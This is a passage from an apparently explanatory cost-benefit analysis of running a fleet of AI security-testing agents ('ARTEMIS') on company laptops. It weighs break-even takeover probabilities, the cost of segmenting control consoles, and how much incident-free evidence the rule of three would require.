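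However, the limit has to hold for every kind of takeover. A company that stages its updates cannot use the 10% row if a thief who controls the console can still command every laptop. Dividing the fleet into ten groups with separate consoles may not help either. If each console is as easy to capture as the original, a takeover somewhere is about ten times as likely but does a tenth of the damage, so the expected loss stays the same. The loss may also not be proportional to the number of devices, since one administrator's laptop can be worth more to a thief than a thousand others.

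The cost of running the fleet and its controls comes out of the same saving. If they cost $150,000 a year, no added risk is acceptable. Running ARTEMIS on 8,000 machines for one night would cost an estimated $146,000, almost the whole year's saving, so a fleet would be worthwhile only with a far cheaper model or at a company with much more to lose from ordinary breaches.

A central tester further weakens the case for the fleet. Suppose a tester on one machine already cuts the chance of a breach by 25%, and the fleet would cut it by 30%. The fleet then saves only another $25,000 a year, and if nothing limits how many devices a takeover can reach, the break-even chance of a takeover is 0.005%. By the rule of three, a company would need about 60,000 fleet-years without a takeover as evidence that the risk is that low. If the controls reliably confined every takeover to 1% of the devices, the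 break-even chance would be 0.5%, and about 600 fleet-years would be enough, provided they came from fleets that do not share a vendor.
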